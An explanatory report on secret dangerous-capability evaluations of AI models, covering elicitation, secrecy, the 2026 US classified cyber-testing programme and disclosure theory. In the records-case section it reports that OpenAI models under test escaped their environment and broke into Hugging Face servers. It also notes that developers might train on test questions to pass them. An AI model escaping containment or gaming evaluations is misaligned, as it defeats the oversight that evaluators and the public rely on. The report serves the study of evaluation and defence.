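# Secret dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models and their effect on defence

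## What these evaluations test and what can be kept secret

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one, as do outside contractors and government institutes. The results help the companies decide how closely to guard a model, and sometimes whether to release it at all. Developers and evaluators keep much of this work from the public, by contract or by choice, and since June 2026 the United States has classified part of its government's testing. Supporters of secrecy argue that publishing what a model can do would help attackers, while opponents argue that the people who could limit an attack may never hear of the danger.

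*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what it can do. A model that behaves as its makers intended can still be dangerous if it obeys the wrong person. The paper lists nine abilities worth testing models for, including carrying out cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, manipulating people, and copying themselves to other computers. Its threshold for extreme harm is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

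### How an evaluation runs

Testers start an evaluation with a harm that somebody fears, then write down who might cause it, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, and where in the chain a model could help. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this description a threat profile. The profile has to specify an attacker because the same model helps different people by different amounts. Carter Musheno compares this to a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each attacker already has some of the rungs, such as training, money or a laboratory, and testers need to find out which of the missing ones the model can supply. A model could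 supply an explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, but not the centrifuges.

Testers cannot cause real harm, such as the release of a pathogen, to see whether a model can help with it, so they choose tasks that represent steps towards that harm. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, described its tasks in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The easiest to run are sets of questions, which a second model can mark against criteria written by specialists. Other tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system to prove that it got in. The Institute also has experts probe a model by hand. Its most laborious method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have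 only existing tools such as internet search.

Anthropic ran an uplift study to measure how much its Claude model helps people draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, describes the study. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write the plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. With groups that small, only a large difference between them would stand out from chance. The Institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it compared.

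Being able to write a plan for a weapon is also far from being able to make one. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different steps. But someone who heard only that "the model gives uplift in virology" could not tell which step the testers had measured.

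Once testers have their tasks, they try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and the AI Security Institute has a separate document on avoiding this, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers reword prompts, give the model tools and software that lets it try again, or train it further on relevant material. They also bypass its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep users from its dangerous abilities. Often they ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. An attacker may later find a way past the safeguards, so testers want to know what the model could do without them. NIST suggests testing a model both with and without safeguards. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable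 than it is if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later score, so careful teams keep separate sets of questions for tuning and scoring.

The result is then compared with a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need for a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 fell short of CB-2. It treated the model as CB-1, though it said it could not be fully confident either way, and therefore applied protections including filters that screen conversations as they happen,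 rewards for people who report ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model.

These thresholds are described in words, so people have to judge whether a set of scores meets one. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on automated tests, and slightly better on some, but other evidence persuaded Anthropic that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field. The AI Security Institute hopes to leave less room for such judgement by deciding in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. It already drafts much of its report before it starts testing the model.

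### Who runs them

Developers do most of the testing. They know how the model works and have full access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace that. But developers also have a commercial interest in the results, which is the main reason to involve outside testers.

Third-party evaluators, who are neither developers nor part of a government, depend on the access the developer gives them. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), they can often do little more than send the model questions and read its answers, for days rather than weeks. Some get more access, up to the model's internal workings and the developer's own test reports.

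Governments also test AI models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of testing in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which wrote the NIST guidance under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. Governments can draw on knowledge that companies lack. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that Anthropic turned to the US nuclear security agency to test its models on nuclear weapons because the information was too sensitive for a private company to handle alone. But a government evaluator may lack the power to act. techUK (2024), a British trade association, pointed out that the UK institute is not a regulator and that developers still decide whether to release their models.

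### What can be secret

An evaluator can keep five things secret: the fact that a test took place, its tasks, the elicitation method, the results, and the threshold or rule for deciding how to respond to the results. The evaluator can withhold any one of these and publish the rest.

Even the existence of a test is sensitive when the model is unreleased. The AI Security Institute gives a code name to each main AI company and a separate one to each pre-release exercise, so that a stray message does not reveal whose model is being tested. Inside the institute, lists of names determine who may see which information.

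Tasks may have to stay secret from the developer too. A company that hosts the model could record every question an evaluator sends, so the Institute wants guarantees against logging. It also wants to keep its full elicitation method secret, while telling developers enough to trust a result and fix the problem.

Evaluators can report results at many levels of detail, from "below the threshold" to a score to the full transcript of what the model wrote. They may also withhold the details of their work in a whole field. The AI Security Institute says that the public outline of its research will not cover the details of its work on dual-use science, meaning science with both peaceful and harmful uses.

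Anthropic publishes its thresholds, while the US government classifies the one in its framework for models with strong cyber abilities. A public threshold can reveal a secret result, because anyone who knows which protections a company attaches to each threshold can infer roughly what its testers found from the protections it uses.

What keeps the information secret also varies. Confidential information is protected by a contract or by its holder's choice. The contract is usually a non-disclosure agreement, and Charnock and colleagues add redaction, monitored reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically. The parties can agree to publish at any time. Classified information is protected by a government's secrecy law. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and the company whose model produced the finding has no more right to publish it than anyone else.

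### Why anyone withholds it

Some secrecy only protects the test, which is a reason to hide its questions but not its scores. If the questions reach the internet, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score then reflects memory. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the questions to pass the test, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Their remedy is a held-out test, whose questions stay private.

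Evaluations can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out something of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Pre-release results can also alert competitors to a coming product and tempt them to rush their own. Much of this concern ends when the model goes on sale.

The most widely applicable reason for secrecy is to avoid helping attackers. Shevlane and colleagues name four kinds of material that could help them: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models that researchers have trained to be dangerous. Questions that measure a model's skill at an attack can also be used to train another model to carry it out. Even a result published without details may encourage someone to try. Shevlane and colleagues repeat the observation that, in the 1940s, the most valuable secret about the atomic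 bomb was that it was possible. True information that is risky to spread is called an information hazard.

Intelligence agencies also worry that publishing a task could expose what they know. The AI Security Institute notes that a detailed account of a threat often requires highly sensitive knowledge of particular routes to harm and of the people who might take them. If a task imitated a method that an agency saw one group attempt, the group would learn from the published task that somebody was watching, even if the method was useless to everyone else.

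Avoiding embarrassment is the least respectable reason for secrecy, and it protects only the company. Few organisations would cite it, but Charnock and colleagues include the damage to a company's reputation if troubling behaviour by its model became public. Outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", and nobody could tell from that line whether the missing pages would help an attacker, a competitor or a critic. NIST offers developers a stricter standard for their public reports, which is to give as much detail on data and methods as they can without creating risks to public safety, so embarrassment would not justify withholding details.

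### Four channels of defence

Defence here means reducing the harm from a capability by repairing the model's safeguards, fixing the outside systems an attacker would target, limiting the model's release, or preparing a response in case an attack succeeds. NIST's guidance includes measures of each kind.

A hypothetical finding shows how they differ. Evaluators lower a model's safeguards and give it the code of several programs that hospitals use to manage prescriptions and patient records. The model repeatedly finds the same kind of flaw, in which a program accepts an instruction without checking who sent it. An attacker who found these flaws could alter doses or lock a ward out of its records.

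A team at the developer repairs the safeguards. Its engineers must know which prompts and tools the evaluators used, whether the model does the same with its safeguards on, and how an attacker's requests would compare with an honest programmer's. They need that comparison because the hospital software's own engineers may want the model to look for the same flaws. Anthropic made a distinction of this sort for Claude Opus 5. It says the model may search for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but safeguards block the search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Engineers who knew only that the model had "scored high on hospital software" could not make such a distinction, so they would have to block everything or guess. The team does not need to know which hospitals run the software.

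The software's makers need almost the opposite information. To fix the flaw, they must know which program and versions it affects, where it is in the code, and how to reproduce it. They don't need the model's name, its score or the elicitation method. Hospitals need even less information. They need to know only that an urgent update exists and what to disconnect until they have installed it. But the finding concerns a class of flaw, and the evaluators tested only a few programs. Other companies may have made the same mistake in untested products, and they can look for it only if somebody describes the class to them. This channel therefore requires the widest audience and the most dangerous details. It also does the most lasting good, because once a flaw is repaired, no model or human attacker can exploit it, whereas a safeguard covers only the model that has it.

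The developer's executives decide whether to limit a model's release, or officials do where the law gives them a say. They can decide without seeing the software flaw itself, but they need to know how much the model adds to the tools attackers already have, how reliably it succeeds, how hard the evaluators tried, and how long the software's makers will take to fix the flaw. They can then postpone the release or, as NIST suggests, first give the model to people who will use it to find and fix such flaws. The decision is most urgent if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it on their own machines, because nobody can recall them afterwards. If an outside evaluator made the finding, the executives cannot consider any of this until the evaluator tells them.

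Some of the people who prepare a response, such as hospital managers, emergency planners and staff at a national cyber agency, may never have used the model. They need to know what kind of failure to expect, in which systems, roughly how soon and how likely it is. A hospital that knows its prescription system could go down or show wrong doses can print medication charts each night, rehearse a day on paper and agree with neighbouring hospitals where ambulances will go. It can do all this without knowing the flaw or the prompts. A general warning that AI is making cyberattacks easier would not be enough, because a hospital has to prepare differently for losing its records than for records that are subtly wrong.

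## How the United States moved from published to classified evaluations

Some of the US government's AI testing was confidential from the start, but until June 2026 a civilian agency led the testing and could publish its findings. President Trump then put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, at the centre of a new programme with classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Officials have since also withheld the programme's rules, which one of them had described as unclassified.

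### Testing under the Commerce Department

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

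In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to draw on expertise from across the government. The first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to design tests together and run joint exercises in fields including nuclear security, biology and conventional weapons. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The NSA therefore had a role in testing AI models well before 2026, but in a group chaired by a civilian institute.

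Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, the renamed center was to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that might threaten national security, chiefly in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons, and to compare American models with those of rival countries.

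CAISI's public reports included two on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. The first, on the models' "shortcomings and risks", came out in September 2025, and the second, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, later wrote that CAISI had found significant security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and that publishing these findings helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe products (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A business choosing a model could act on such a report without a security clearance or any contact with the government.

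Four days after the second DeepSeek report, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They covered testing before and after a model's release and allowed it to take place "in classified environments", which evaluators need if their tasks contain secret material. NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from other parts of the government could take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not yet been released. NIST gave only the number completed, though several websites have since wrongly reported that CAISI published all of the evaluations.

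### What the executive order changed

Concern about dangerous AI capabilities grew in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company at first withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave to a limited group of organisations to search for software weaknesses. At the end of April the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about the dangers of such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cited two unnamed sources who said the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI for federal, state and local government. In May Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing.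 A White House official called talk of a coming executive order speculation.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 makes the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian organisations defend their networks, jointly responsible for testing. It gave them 60 days to set up the programme. The Commerce Department had run the government's testing until then, but the order only requires that it be consulted, through the director of NIST.

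Clause (a) requires the three bodies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its own model performed. The clause covers only cyber capabilities. Nothing in section 3 classifies tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, although other secrecy rules may apply to those.

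It is less clear who makes the final decision. After the passages on the threshold and on sharing, the clause assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials. Senator Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share an assessment, while Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The phrase could also refer to the threshold. Koopman's reading fits the rest of the section best, because clause (b) uses "determine" for the judgement on a particular model.

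Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the general public may wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). In return for access, the government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The section does not require anyone to publish anything.

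Clause (c) bars officials from using the section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A high score on the classified tests therefore gives the government no new power to stop a release. The government may still use its existing powers, as it did ten days later when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

Koopman objects that only part of the scheme is voluntary (Breaking Defense, 2026). A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but it cannot refuse the label or contest the benchmark behind it. Section 3 attaches no penalty to the label, but customers and investors might still treat a covered model differently, and its developer could not show them that the government had made a mistake.

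### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The report, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, is based on accounts from people "familiar with the matter". They said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and that the White House had also ordered CAISI to take down its May announcement of the new agreements. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies, but without public reports.

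The Journal's sources gave two explanations for the halt. One was growing concern about national security, which Gizmodo, in its summary of the report, connected with fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The other was rivalry, as some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, and some were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Both explanations may be true. On the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that the administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

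A plausible justification for such a pause is that in June the agencies had not yet decided which results to classify, although no official is on record giving it. If CAISI had published a model's cyber scores that month and the NSA had classified the same kind of result in August, nobody could have made the scores secret again. But the reported instruction covered CAISI's model assessments in general, while the order's classified process covers only cyber.

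On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He accepted much of the security case, writing that the NSA's expertise was critical and that the government could not ignore the risk that adversaries would steal American technology or tamper with models. But he objected to losing findings that other researchers could build on, and he valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", alongside the NSA's work. Officials would then need a reason to withhold a result, such as the danger of publishing it.

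Some publication continued after the halt. In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop cyberattack tools. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on 16 June. That assessment appears on the centre's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the centre's latest name. Either the instruction had exceptions or somebody relaxed it, and no official has explained which.

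Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and an attacker could test their hacking abilities without waiting for a government report. The case for secrecy is therefore weaker than for an unreleased American model, which only the developer and a few others can use. Publication also suits the government's aim of showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. Either reason could explain the choice of what to publish.

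Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models became narrower. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited press reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although Trump's AI Action Plan required it to study the subject and publish "as appropriate" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why assessment reports had been blocked and why documents about the agreements with developers had been removed, and requested answers by 1 September.

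### A framework that only the companies could read

The 60 days for the voluntary framework ended on 1 August. Two days later, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. Just because something was unclassified, the official said, "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, also distinguished the benchmarks and thresholds, which the government had classified, from the framework, which was unclassified but unpublished.

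OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already read a draft. They sent the White House joint comments, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The companies wanted to keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Nobody outside this group could comment or tell whether the companies had gained anything else.

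Officials discussed the next steps with the large developers on 4 August. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, were to know the details, according to an article reproduced in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House also told developers that month that the programme would exclude open-weight models. On the same day, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice worldwide. The exclusion limits what the secret tests can do for defence, because once an open-weight model matches the hacking ability of a covered one, attackers can use it without the programme having tested it.

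Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, had written to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework with a sound technical basis. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. They argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese ones. The senators gave the administration 30 days to send an unclassified answer. Like Budd, they did not ask for everything to be public, and they allowed a classified annex if one was needed.

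The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland on 27 August, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies had joined the programme, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September groups on the left and the right had formed a coalition to demand the framework's publication, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies had received.

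### The records case

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns and litigates against abuses of government power, requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The group sued the agencies on 1 September.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gives one side's account of the dispute. The group asked for the text of the framework, the terms on which companies took part, the companies' names, and the rules for granting early access to a model, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its lawyers argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company left out cannot find out why. They also asked for a quick answer, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may bring another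 secret decision.

The lawyers also made an argument about safety. In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI and two independent evaluators had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The government had stayed silent, the lawyers said, so other evaluators could not tell whether the federal review tested for the same failure, or whether its requirements conflicted with the repairs that companies were making. The contrast is fair, but the framework might not settle the question, because a list of what the government tests for could well be in the classified benchmarks, which the group had not requested.

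The first records arrived within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of the pages. Readers could learn little more than that Kratsios and another senior technology official had taken part in the discussions. The parties reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

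The government refused that narrower request in full on 30 October, and the news came out in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI disputes, gives the fullest description of the refusal in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which is based on the government's letter and its index of the records. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said they could not release any part of them.

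One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order from 24 May, which the government gave as its record of the programme's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners who could have a covered model before its release. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the same executive order. No record in the index is described as containing those terms.

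The officials withheld the draft order as legal advice and internal deliberation, and the messages partly as confidential business information. For both the messages and the framework, they also cited Exemption 1, the Act's protection for national security secrets, and a law on sharing cyber security information. They wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

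Exemption 1 protects only records that the government has properly classified. Yet in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been wrong or meant only part of it, or the government may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims. A judge who doubted them could read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemption applies.

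### The government's case for secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy only briefly. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The order, the refusal and the nature of the tests can support a fuller case for secrecy.

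The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmarks. The NSA knows a great deal about how foreign hackers work and where computer systems are weak, and a good test of advanced hacking would draw on that knowledge. Publishing the tasks would reveal some of it. It could also help attackers improve their own models, as Campus Technology acknowledges in an article critical of the secrecy. If the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. A public list of the models above the threshold would show foreign spies which ones were most worth stealing.

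The programme also depends on trust, because developers can refuse to take part. Companies are asked to hand over unreleased models, and they have often given CAISI versions without safeguards. According to the refusal letter, the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. If a company's list were published, it might withhold its next model, and the government could not test that model before release. The names could also help attackers, since each partner holds a powerful model that few others have.

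Secrecy also carries risks for the agencies, because gathering the details of many unreleased models in government systems makes those systems a target. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern in July. This is a reason for the agencies to limit what they collect and guard it well, but it hardly justifies publishing the details.

These arguments are weaker grounds for withholding the whole framework. Several of the largest AI companies already know what it contains, so the government is keeping it mainly from Congress, smaller developers and the public. Some passages might still help an adversary, such as those on which abilities trigger a review or how agencies protect the models they receive. But officials could black out those passages and release the steps a developer must follow, unless the two are inseparable, as the government claims in its refusal letter. Nobody outside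 the programme can currently check that claim. The government's main ground for withholding the draft order is the privacy of legal advice, which has little to do with attackers.

### New names and new promises

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This probably explains why CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late November its official page still gave it the task of leading "unclassified evaluations", in nearly the same words as in June 2025. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October Reuters report carried by CNA, said the center also had a part in the new framework. It also mentioned plans to bring three of the center's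 senior officials closer to the president's advisers. The center thus kept its civilian remit on paper, but the tests that decide whether a model is covered are classified.

Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cyber security, biosecurity and how AI companies report hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its deadline is therefore in early 2027.

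Meanwhile the White House turned to checks inside the companies. At the end of September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce by the same date how it would introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies were to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by then to review compliance.

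An external auditor could catch a danger that a company's own staff missed or played down. But none of the milestones CNA lists requires anyone to publish an auditor's findings or pass them to the makers of vulnerable software.

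## When withholding a finding helps defenders

A published finding reaches attackers as well as defenders, so an evaluator who hides one from attackers also hides it from many people who could limit the harm. The argument for withholding a finding has four premises: it would tell attackers something they don't already know, they would not soon discover it themselves, the people who are told can act on it, and leaks are rare. Specialists in computer security and biology have argued over similar premises for more than twenty years, and most of the evidence comes from their fields.

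In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argued that the choice to disclose should depend on how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. He wanted to explain why two groups of experts give opposite advice. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a good system stays safe even when everyone knows how it works, while military planners prefer the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". On Swire's account, it is better to keep quiet when disclosure would help only attackers, as with the position of booby traps around a military base, and to publish when it would help only defenders. Often it would help both, and then the answer depends on which side can do more with the information.

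Swire concluded that secrecy works for armies because they know who their defenders are and can order them to act. Disclosure is more useful when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can make them install a fix. An AI developer repairing its own model's safeguards can work in secret as an army does, because it knows who has to make the repair and can direct them. It has no such control over the makers of hospital software in the earlier example, and may not know which of their products share the flaw.

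### What a finding tells attackers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named several ways that information can help an attacker. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable group may be able to work out the details once it knows that something is possible. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because an attacker who sees what experts worry about can skip much of the search for ways to do harm.

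A single finding can carry all three hazards. A transcript in which a model breaks into a hospital program is a data hazard, and the statement that the model can do it is an idea hazard. If a government reveals that it tests for this attack and few others, it also creates an attention hazard. Redacting the transcript removes only the data hazard.

There is some historical evidence for the vaguer hazards. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that when the Geneva protocols publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan concluded that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. A more recent case is the assembly of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argues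 that media coverage of the published methods spelled out their implications for anyone who might want to cause harm. But the Japanese and al-Qaeda examples concern why a group started a programme, not how much the information helped it succeed.

Secrecy can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. An adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues think late attempts at secrecy are especially risky, because a public dispute over whether to release something reveals to attackers which methods experts fear. They advise scientists to consider the hazard before they do the work. An AI evaluator could follow this advice by deciding, before running a test, who would see each possible result.

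How much a disclosure helps attackers also depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on the kind of information. Ready-made attack code helps people with almost no expertise, whereas a new scientific insight helps experts who were close to finding it themselves. A model's weights help those who could not afford to train it. By the same reasoning, a transcript containing a working attack would help beginners, and an elicitation method would help a competent group that already had the model. A score alone would do little more than help an attacker choose a model.

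Biological projects need so many kinds of knowledge that one finding may not be enough to complete them. Lewis and colleagues compare that knowledge to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and any piece is less hazardous while many others are missing. If a model can write a protocol but its users still fail in the laboratory, as in the trial with mid-2025 models, laboratory skill is one of the missing pieces. A finding that a model had given users that skill would deserve more protection than another high score on written questions.

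### Whether attackers would find it themselves

Withholding a finding achieves little if attackers will soon discover it independently or hear it from other attackers. People who want to publish often also argue that a rival team will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could use it, and the field would end up publishing everything. They want researchers to ask instead which rule the whole field should follow.

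Withholding a finding can help defenders even when the most capable attackers could reproduce it. In 2019 OpenAI released its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile. A state that ran disinformation campaigns might have managed the same, but many other wrongdoers had neither the skill nor the computing power.

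Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about biology. Scientists can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know the facts already or soon will. But publishing even these facts is risky when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since a lot of them would never have discovered them on their own.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often someone finds a software flaw that another person has already found. RAND, an American research institute, examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret so it could exploit them. It estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in web browsers, phone software and other programs, and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered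 within a year. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap. Flaws worth stockpiling may be unusually hard to find, while many people search popular browsers for flaws and report them.

Even by the higher estimate, most flaws went a year without a second finder, which supports secrecy more than the programmers' slogan would suggest. But both studies predate AI models that can search code for flaws. If a model found a flaw in an afternoon, another person with the same model and a similar prompt may find it as quickly. The studies' rediscovery rates could therefore be far too low for findings that come from a widely available model.

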